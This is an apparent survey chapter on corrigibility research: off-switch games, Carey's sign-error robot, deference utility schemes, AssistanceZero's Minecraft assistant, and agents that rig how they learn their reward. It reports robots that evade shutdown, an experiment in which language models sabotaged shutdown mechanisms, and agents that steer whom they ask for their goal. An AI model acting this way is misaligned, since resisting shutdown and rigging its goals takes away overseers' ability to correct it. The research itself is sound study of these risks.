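### An error in the reward function

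*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can defeat the off switch. In the paper's first game, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the robot's program has the wrong sign and computes 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that route whatever the human tells it.

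In 5% of games, the sign error occurs and θ = 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. The faulty robot has the right amount of uncertainty about θ but none about the sign, so it is sure that carrying on is worth at least 2. Giving it the option to shut down partway doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0.

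A switch that the robot can't overrule does help. The human orders the safe route and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a path on which nobody can press the switch, it takes that path, and the average is negative again.

Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, robots that work properly shut down too and do nothing useful. If it exactly matches what the robot expects to gain by carrying on, the robot is indifferent to being switched off. A trivial gain, such as another use for the switch's parts, is then enough to make it avoid the switch.

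These results are consistent with the earlier theorems. Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that a robot with the correct posterior never lowers the human's expected reward by departing from orders, but Carey's faulty robot has the wrong posterior. A robot that knew about the 10% chance of a sign error would behave better, since an order to stop would be strong evidence of the error. Carey replies that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation and require them to foresee their own mistakes. He would rather shutdown depend on one small, verified piece of software than on an entire prior being right.

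Sign errors are presumably easier to catch than most mistakes. But the Lavaland robot that saw only colours, and the reward models that all favoured lists, were certain of something false for less obvious reasons. An agent with either error would have had no reason to wait for a human on those points.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The best joint plan may then have the robot act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and the robot shares the human's goal.

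In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
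| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, running the code yields −1 on average, so the person says no. On version 2.0 it yields +2, so the person says yes. The average payoff is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The person then knows that a request always means modern code, and approves it only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

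The person can learn something about which code the assistant has from whether it waits, but not if it always waits. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always wait, and the person would get every case right, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. The same is true if the human already knows everything the robot knows.

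So one might expect the robot to defer more as the human becomes better informed, but it can defer less. In a second version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. The person approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If the person sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to wait with code B. A request then always means code B, which the person refuses only on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.33. Always waiting would give only 1.17, because the person would have to give the same answer for both types of code on each version. Seeing the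 full number makes it more valuable for the person to know which code a request is about, and the assistant can only convey that by asking less often.

Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the robot defers less after it loses information or gains the ability to send one more message. Some of these effects remain when the human ignores what a request implies about the robot's observations. Giving such a human more information can lower the average reward, which gives the robot a reason to keep the human less informed.

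These robots share the human's goal and bypass the human because the human gets more reward that way, so they do no harm. But a robot with the wrong reward function could bypass the human in the same situations, and the human would have no chance to correct it. The more private information a robot has, the less people can infer from its deference about whether its goal is right.

### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

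Several recent proposals build deference into the agent's goal, so that it no longer depends on what the agent has yet to learn. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five utilities, in order of priority:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
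4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that the lower priorities can't outweigh deference. Suppose the task is worth between −6 and 6 and has weight 1. Weights of 13 for avoiding irreversible effects, 14 for truth, 15 for the switch and 27 for deference then satisfy the conditions, provided that a constant that depends on the impact measure takes its most favourable value. By waiting instead of acting, the agent gains 2 × 27 = 54 on deference, while the most it could lose on truth, impact and the task together is 28 + 13 + 12 = 53.

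This agent waits even if it is certain that the act is worth +4 and knows that the human often errs. Nayebi points out that it also avoids the effects Garber and colleagues found, because its reason for waiting does not depend on what the agent or the human knows. However, the agent does not correct the human's mistakes. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the task is expected to do harm.

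The guarantees are weaker when the agent has to learn its utilities. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error in the learned utilities. But that error has to be small in every possible situation, which the language-model experiments showed is hard to achieve.

The theorem's conditions are very restrictive over several rounds. Each safety margin has to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted utilities' maximum sizes, where γ is the discount rate. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and the first four weights add up to more than four times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a discount rate values a reward two steps away at most at about 1% of an immediate one, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan ahead.

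Benavoli and colleagues prefer ranking obedience strictly above task completion to combining the two in a weighted sum. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 10 and finishing a task is worth 4, one task can't justify disobedience, but three tasks can, because together they are worth 12. Whatever finite weight obedience has, enough tasks will outweigh it. Under a strict ranking, the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties. They recommend building this ranking in, because an agent could easily fail to learn it from comparisons, for instance if the data leave out whether the human had ordered a shutdown.

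Schlatter and colleagues told language models that they would be shut down before finishing a set of tasks. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to keep working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take precedence over the user's.

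A strict ranking can also lead to odd behavior when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since every trip carries some risk. They consider shutdown an easier case because the order is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But unless its designers exclude such trade-offs, an agent that always puts obedience first would give up any amount of useful work to make the switch even slightly more likely to work.

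*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, changes the reward instead of adding a ranking. Each action is scored by the reward the agent would expect if it could refuse any change to its goal without losing reward. The agent also gets a small bonus for accepting changes, according to *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a post about the same method. Suppose an action is worth 4 if the agent can refuse a change without losing reward. With a bonus of 0.1, accepting the change is worth 4.1. If resisting the change loses 0.5, resisting is worth 3.5, so the agent has no reason to resist. So far the tests have been in small grid worlds.

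The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach, which starts from a result about preferences. Under his assumptions, as set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. Carey showed that making the agent exactly indifferent is a fragile solution, because any small gain leads such an agent to prevent or cause the press.

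Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it prefers neither, even if one is made slightly better. A delivery robot of this kind would prefer six deliveries to five on a day when it runs until evening, and three to two on a day when someone switches it off at noon. But it would have no preference between a short day and a long one, even if the long day came with an extra delivery. It therefore has no reason to give up deliveries to stop someone from pressing the switch, and it isn't tempted by the spare parts that swayed Carey's indifferent robot. This doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward, so a full update, or even a sign error, would not by itself make the robot prefer to stay on.

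An agent with no preference between short and long days still needs a rule for choosing between them when it loses nothing by resisting shutdown. Thornley and his collaborators have it choose at random, and in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) they extend this approach to other reinforcement learning agents and to language models.

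## Building a house in Minecraft without being told the plan

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game, in which the agent considers one action and the human gives one answer. Most help takes many steps, and a helper learns much of what it needs by watching the other person work. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained an assistant for a longer game, in which it helps someone build a house in Minecraft and only that person can see the plan.

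### The assistance game

The general definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An assistance game extends a Markov decision process, with its states and discount rate γ, to two players and a hidden goal:

- The human and the robot each have their own set of actions, and the next state s′ has probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depends on what both of them do.
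- The reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on a goal θ from a set of possible goals.
- Both players know the probability distribution over starting states and goals.

The starting state and the goal are drawn at random, and only the human sees the goal. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ). If the human wants coffee, both players earn reward when the human gets it, and the robot gains nothing from having coffee itself.

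In an assistance game, a person can often do better by teaching the robot than by acting as if nobody were watching, which is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From this the robot learns only that θ is at least 0.5, so it estimates 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 by doing this, but the robot's output is worth 3.2 more.

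Planning for both players at once is hard. It becomes easier if the human's policy π_H is fixed, because the human is then just one more source of chance in the robot's surroundings, like the weather:

P(s′ | s, a_R, θ) = sum over a_H of π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

The robot knows everything in this formula except θ. It therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process with a partly hidden state. The hidden part never changes, and every human action gives evidence about it. The robot uses π_H to update its belief about θ, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but it now acts while it learns, and its actions affect what it can learn later. The visible state and the belief together contain all the information it needs to choose well. Solving a POMDP exactly is infeasible for all but small problems, and earlier work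 on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals.

### Scoring by the goal instead of by approval

An agent that trains on ratings earns reward when its behaviour looks good to a person, or to a model of one, which is why the robot hand earned reward for only appearing to grasp an object. In an assistance game it would have earned nothing, because the reward depends on θ and not on anyone's opinion. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to prefer assistance games to training on human feedback. Another reason it gives is that language models usually train on ratings of single responses, which discourages them from asking a question now to give a better answer later.

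But something has to compute the reward. In training, a simulator samples the goal, so it can score the assistant exactly. Nobody can score the assistant this way when it works with real people, so it has to rely on what it learned in simulation about how people's actions relate to their goals. The goals and people in the simulator therefore need to be realistic.

### The building task

Laidlaw and colleagues' game takes place in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every position and block type, there are more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The goal θ is a complete house, and there are about 10^400 possible goals.

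Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of block placements and removals that would turn the present state into the goal. The reward for a step is the fall in this distance:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block action earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The paper prints the two terms in reverse, which would penalise correct actions, but its text makes the intended sign clear. Breaking a correct block loses the point earned by placing it, so the assistant can't accumulate points by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block. By contrast, a vacuum robot that earns a point whenever it picks up dirt can accumulate points by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

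### Why trial and error leads to doing nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that tries actions and makes the ones that turn out well more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, it learned to do almost nothing, for reasons that build on one another:

1. At first the assistant acts at random, and nearly every block it places or breaks is wrong.
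2. A guess that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, so guessing pays only if p is above 0.5. An untrained network is nowhere near that, and the clearest lesson from its early experience is to leave blocks alone.
3. As the assistant touches fewer blocks, it gets fewer chances to discover that a guess based on the human's latest moves would have paid off.
4. The few lessons it does get are noisy. The reward includes points from the human's blocks, an episode can last 1,500 steps, and even a sensible guess is wrong for some houses.

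To help the assistant learn, the researchers rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself, although the task is then no longer an assistance game and the reward could encourage the assistant to keep the human from building. They also added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best version of the assistant built 7% of the house.

### Planning with a guess about the house

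AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which picks moves by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many sequences of moves and favouring those that turn out well. This requires knowing each move's result and reward. In the building game, the result depends on what the human does next and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both the human's actions and the plan. The network takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's own actions, an estimate of future reward, probabilities for the human's next action, and probabilities for the block type at each position in the finished house.

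Each simulation starts from the present situation and repeats three steps until it reaches a situation that the search has not yet visited.

1. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Q(a) is the average result of that action so far, π(a) is the probability the network gives it, N(a) is how often the search has tried it here, N is the total for all actions, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried.
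2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.

The network then estimates the future reward from the new situation, and the search uses this estimate to update Q for the actions that led there. In training, the assistant runs 100 such simulations before each move and usually takes the action that the search tried most often.

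Suppose the network gives a position an 80% chance of being stone in the finished house and a 20% chance of being empty. Placing stone there gives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the search favours it. If the chance of stone were 30%, the average would be −0.4, and the assistant would leave the position alone until it had seen more. The network also updates its predictions about the house after each simulated human action, so the search can take into account the benefit of waiting for more information.

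This design avoids PPO's problem because the network doesn't have to learn its predictions from reward. The training program has access to the finished house, so it can correct the network's prediction for every position at every step, even while the assistant is standing still. The assistant can therefore learn to infer the plan from the human's moves before it risks placing a wrong block. It needs memory to do this. In a smaller test, a version without memory built none of the house, while the full version built about 25%.

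Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that were not in the training set. A program that imitates recorded players took the place of the human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
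| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human got more of the house built with 42 fewer block actions. The last row shows that the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. By the end of training, the network had learned what the search had found.

### The simulated builder

All of this depends on π_H, the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one of them with some randomness to approximate a noisily rational person. Three learned by imitation from 18 recorded sessions with five people. The other three used piKL, which runs a tree search for reward but starts from the imitation model's probabilities, so they plan ahead while still acting much like a person.

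| Model of the human | Typical probability given to a real person's action | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational (PPO) | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% |
| piKL | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

(The probabilities are converted from the paper's average prediction errors for people building alone, assuming natural logarithms.) The noisily rational model predicted people very poorly. It builds far too fast, and thousands of possible actions allow many sensible orders for placing the same blocks. The imitation model predicts single actions well, but its small errors add up and it falls behind. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models, the reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants and piKL the best.

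A wrong model of the human can also make a robot impossible to correct. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot build one of two shapes. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person isn't trying to teach expects this move with probability 1 if the goal is A and 0.5 if it is B. If it started with a 25% belief in A, that belief rises only to 40%, so the robot completes shape B, and no other move by the person would have stopped it. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves would conclude that the goal is A, because someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top.

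The piKL builder in Minecraft plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it has no reason to teach it. AssistanceZero therefore finds a good response to one fixed way of building but doesn't solve the whole game. The builder may still do some teaching that it picked up from the recordings, because half of them show people working with an experienced player as their assistant.

### Sixteen people and their houses

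The researchers then replaced the simulated builder with 16 real people. Each participant saw a different house from the test set on their screen as a transparent blueprint. They built it once for practice and then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained to imitate an expert. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them which assistant they had.

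Sixteen participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The sample is small, but the gap between AssistanceZero and the imitation assistant is well outside the margins of error (±0.4 and ±0.3).

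The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants most. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a case in which it had built the stone walls one block too tall. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped break the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour. A broken block is evidence about the plan, and because most houses have level walls, it presumably changed the network's prediction for the whole top row. As in the off-switch game, the correction works because the assistant is still unsure of the goal.

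The task was narrower than the figure of 10^400 goals suggests, because almost all of those arrangements are random jumbles of blocks. The actual goals were houses that people had built for an earlier dataset. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection, so much of its skill is probably knowledge of what such houses look like. Nobody tested it with a player who wanted to build something else, such as a boat, and a goal far from anything in training could mislead it much as lava misled the robot that saw only colours. The players also knew exactly what they wanted, and each assistant served only one of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when an assistant serves several people who want different things, some may have reason to misrepresent their preferences.

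The study doesn't test the argument against training on ratings either, because none of its assistants trained that way. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a person would find it hard to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. They compared AssistanceZero with an imitation assistant, which had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, on top of 10,000 simulated episodes of solo building. AssistanceZero practised with a simulated partner for about eight million steps. The result is good evidence that an assistance game of this size can be solved well enough to help people, but weaker evidence that other methods can't do the same.

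### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch an assistance game for language models. Messages replace block actions, and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user, who knows the task, and another reads the description and judges whether the conversation completed it. An assistant that convinced the user the task was done without completing it would get a low score. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden even from the user, so that the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed.

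Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small assistants in much this way. Their judges see the user's goal, which is hidden from the assistant, but they still rate the quality of its responses, so the reward is still a kind of approval. The researchers changed only the simulated user. In a study of 283 people with writing tasks, an assistant trained with a language model told to play a user did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. An assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

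The first assistant had adapted to its training partner. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing user but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, whereas the second assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5. Using a larger model to play the role didn't significantly help. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) suggests that role-playing is a poor substitute because a simulated user based on GPT-4o writes simple, direct messages that make the assistant's job easier than it is with real users. A realistic simulated user also has to keep pursuing the goal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains simulated users to do this while sounding natural, which is similar to how piKL balances reward and imitation.

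In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used a reward closer to that of the Minecraft game. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. A simulated user with the full description answered the assistant's questions, and the assistant's reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. With one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, it stayed at about 14%, so the assistant had learned to ask rather than to guess.

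The benefit carried over to 76 people who tried to reproduce an image they could see. The trained assistant's images were closer to the target, after an average of 2.8 answers per image instead of 4.9. Its questions were longer, but each round took about a minute and a half less. These people also had the equivalent of a blueprint, so the study provides little evidence about users who are still deciding what they want. The assistant also didn't learn when to stop asking questions. When it could decide how many to ask in simulation, it stopped too soon and recovered fewer details.

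*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also trains with simulated users but leaves the hidden goal out of the reward. The assistant instead maximises ratings from the simulated user or from a judge that sees only the conversation, which again gives it an incentive to look helpful.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that needs no training. They argue that existing solvers for assistance games can't handle goals and actions written in ordinary language. Their assistant writes down a few guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks, it satisfied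 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It asked fewer when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. All of the users were simulated.

For programming, *PersonaChatBench* (2026) is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. It has 100 hard problems with tests hidden from both the assistant and the simulated user, but it evaluates assistants rather than training them.

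## An agent that chooses whom to ask for its goal

In the Minecraft game, the simulator picks the house before play starts, so the assistant cannot change which house is right. Other ways of learning a goal lack this protection. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it, as the Atari agent did with human comparisons. If the agent's actions affect what people tell it, the agent can steer its learning towards whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

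In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker's reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor's, R_D, gives 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the most reward by asking the mother, and so picks a career without learning anything.

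### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning rule gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The child's rule gives R_B probability 1 if the answer is "banker" and R_D probability 1 if it is "doctor", whichever parent answers. The agent's prior over the two answers determines whether it can abuse this rule.

Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the history only provides evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | world) such that, for every history,

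P(R | h) = sum over worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | h)

The agent's actions can then affect how much it finds out, but they have no effect on the answer it is looking for.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. Each history leads to an average reward function, in which every candidate counts in proportion to its probability. Learning is unriggable if the expected goal,

sum over h of P(h | policy) × (average reward function after h),

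is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. If the agent can change the expected goal, learning is riggable. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. The child's rule can fall into any of the three classes:

| What the child believes about the parents | Expected goal if it asks the mother | Expected goal if it asks the father | Learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | half R_B, half R_D | half R_B, half R_D | uninfluenceable |
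| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | half R_B, half R_D | half R_B, half R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world that the child can learn from either of them. If all four combinations of opinions are possible, there is no such fact. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D, so R_B and R_D would each have to be the right goal in the same world. The choice of parent therefore determines the goal, although the child can't predict which goal a choice will produce.

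Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the expected goal stays the same. But the agent now earns its reward when its own side doesn't win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it wins half its games when it tries to win and can lose nearly all of them when it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

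Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable rule has the same expected goals, and so the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable rule over a large enough set of possible worlds. The matching rule can be strange. If the child considers all four combinations equally likely, one such rule assigns the goal 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D to the world where both parents say "banker", so the child would lose reward for succeeding as a doctor. The result is useful for proofs but offers little reassurance about behaviour, because it also implies that some uninfluenceable agent loses at chess in exactly the same way.

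### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then built the example as a grid of four columns and three rows. The agent starts in the middle row with the father one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent reaches determines its goal. Until then, it gives R_B and R_D equal weight.

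A second agent had to pursue whatever goal the mother would state, whether or not it asked her. The researchers treated this as the true goal. They trained both agents 1,000 times in each setup with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | True reward | Reward of the second agent |
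|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

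Even when the agent knows the mother will say "banker", it walks over to hear her say it, because its rule counts only answers it has received. It takes two steps to reach her, two back and one more to the money. The second agent goes straight to the money and saves 0.4.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither of them. Until it asks, half of its goal is R_B, so taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the father and fetching the stethoscope is worth only 0.7. Taking the money is a wasted step under the goal that both parents would have given it.

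When all four combinations are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and then the agent fetches the wrong item and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. This shortfall depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had chosen the father, the agent would have earned the full 5.2. The agent that avoids both parents is more worrying, because its behaviour is wrong whichever parent is right.

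### Losing reward under every candidate goal

The pointless trip to the mother is worse than going straight to the money under both R_B (9.5 against 9.9) and R_D (−0.5 against −0.1). The agent accepts a certain loss under every goal it might have because the trip changes which goal it ends up with. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. In the version without a grid, the child would accept a larger loss. It would still ask the mother if doing so carried a penalty of 1 under every goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that comes from asking the father.

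They prove that an agent with unriggable learning never throws reward away in this way if it follows its best policy, but that for any riggable rule, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others. It must preserve weighted averages, and the choice among them must depend on the history in the same way as before. A riggable rule may therefore cause no visible trouble with its present reward functions but make the agent throw reward away when applied to different ones.

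### Avoiding an unwelcome answer

Five years earlier, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analysed agents that avoid learning their goals. Armstrong imagines an agent that considers it equally likely that its goal should be baking cakes or killing people. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

One mistake is to judge future actions by present values. If the agent asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths, with equal probability. These outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its present half-and-half values, so asking is worth 1 on average. Acting without asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it judged each outcome by the values it would hold at the time, asking would be worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and it would ask.

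That correction fails once the agent can predict the answer. If it knows that people will say "cake", asking is worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. The gridworld agent avoids its parents for the same reason.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics, which says that no action may change the probability the agent expects to give to a goal. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs already follow this rule, since someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today. An agent that follows the rule and knows people would say "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

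The rule has to hold given any fact, as well as on average. An agent might expect to hear that the right goal is whichever one turns out to be harder. This favours neither cake nor death, but the agent would still rather not hear it. The chess agent likewise exploits a rule that holds only on average. Its swap leaves the overall chance of each reward function at 50%, but given that the coin lands heads, it changes the chance of being rewarded for a white win from 100% to 0%. The stricter rule forbids the swap. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that obeys this rule, and that the rule may be too strict to be useful.

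He therefore proposes a second design, which compensates the agent for changes to its goal. When its goal changes from u to v, its new reward becomes

v − (expected v if the change happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)

If the agent expects 10 under the old goal and 1 under the new one, it expects 1 − 1 + 10 = 10 after the change, the same as before, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But like Carey's indifferent robot, it also has no reason to keep the mechanism for changing its goal in working order. It would also give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

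### The reward that someone would have stated

The gridworld's second agent uses a different remedy, which works for any learning rule. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that reward function itself. If the instruction refers instead to what someone put there an hour ago, the agent can't change it. It also can't change what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still replace what is in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what the person would have written.

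To apply this in general, the designer picks a default policy and defines

P(R | world) = sum over h of P(h | default policy, world) × P(R | h)

This is the probability that the original rule would have given R if the agent had followed the default policy. The agent's actual actions don't appear in the formula, so learning becomes uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk three steps east to the mother, so her answer became the true goal. The idea builds on *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which used causal diagrams to find designs that leave an agent no incentive to tamper with its reward function or with the information that goes into it.

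The remedy is demanding for the designer, who has to choose a default policy that determines whose answer counts. The agent also has to work out what would have happened under that policy, which is easy if it can go and ask the mother and much harder if it has to imagine a world in which nobody switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. So the designer has to settle the process in advance and define its terms, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. People can still give new answers if a fixed rule interprets them, but they can't safely repair the rule, even though designers usually discover mistakes in a rule only after the agent has started to use it.

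Learning is more naturally uninfluenceable in assistance games, because the person's answers are only evidence about a goal that is already fixed, and an answer given under pressure is weak evidence. Under the child's rule, by contrast, whatever a parent says becomes the goal. But this protection depends on how accurately the agent models people. An agent that assumes people always speak sincerely has no reason to frighten them into an answer, because in its model fear can't change what they say. If it frightens someone for another reason, though, it will believe whatever they then say.

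### Raters who see only the log

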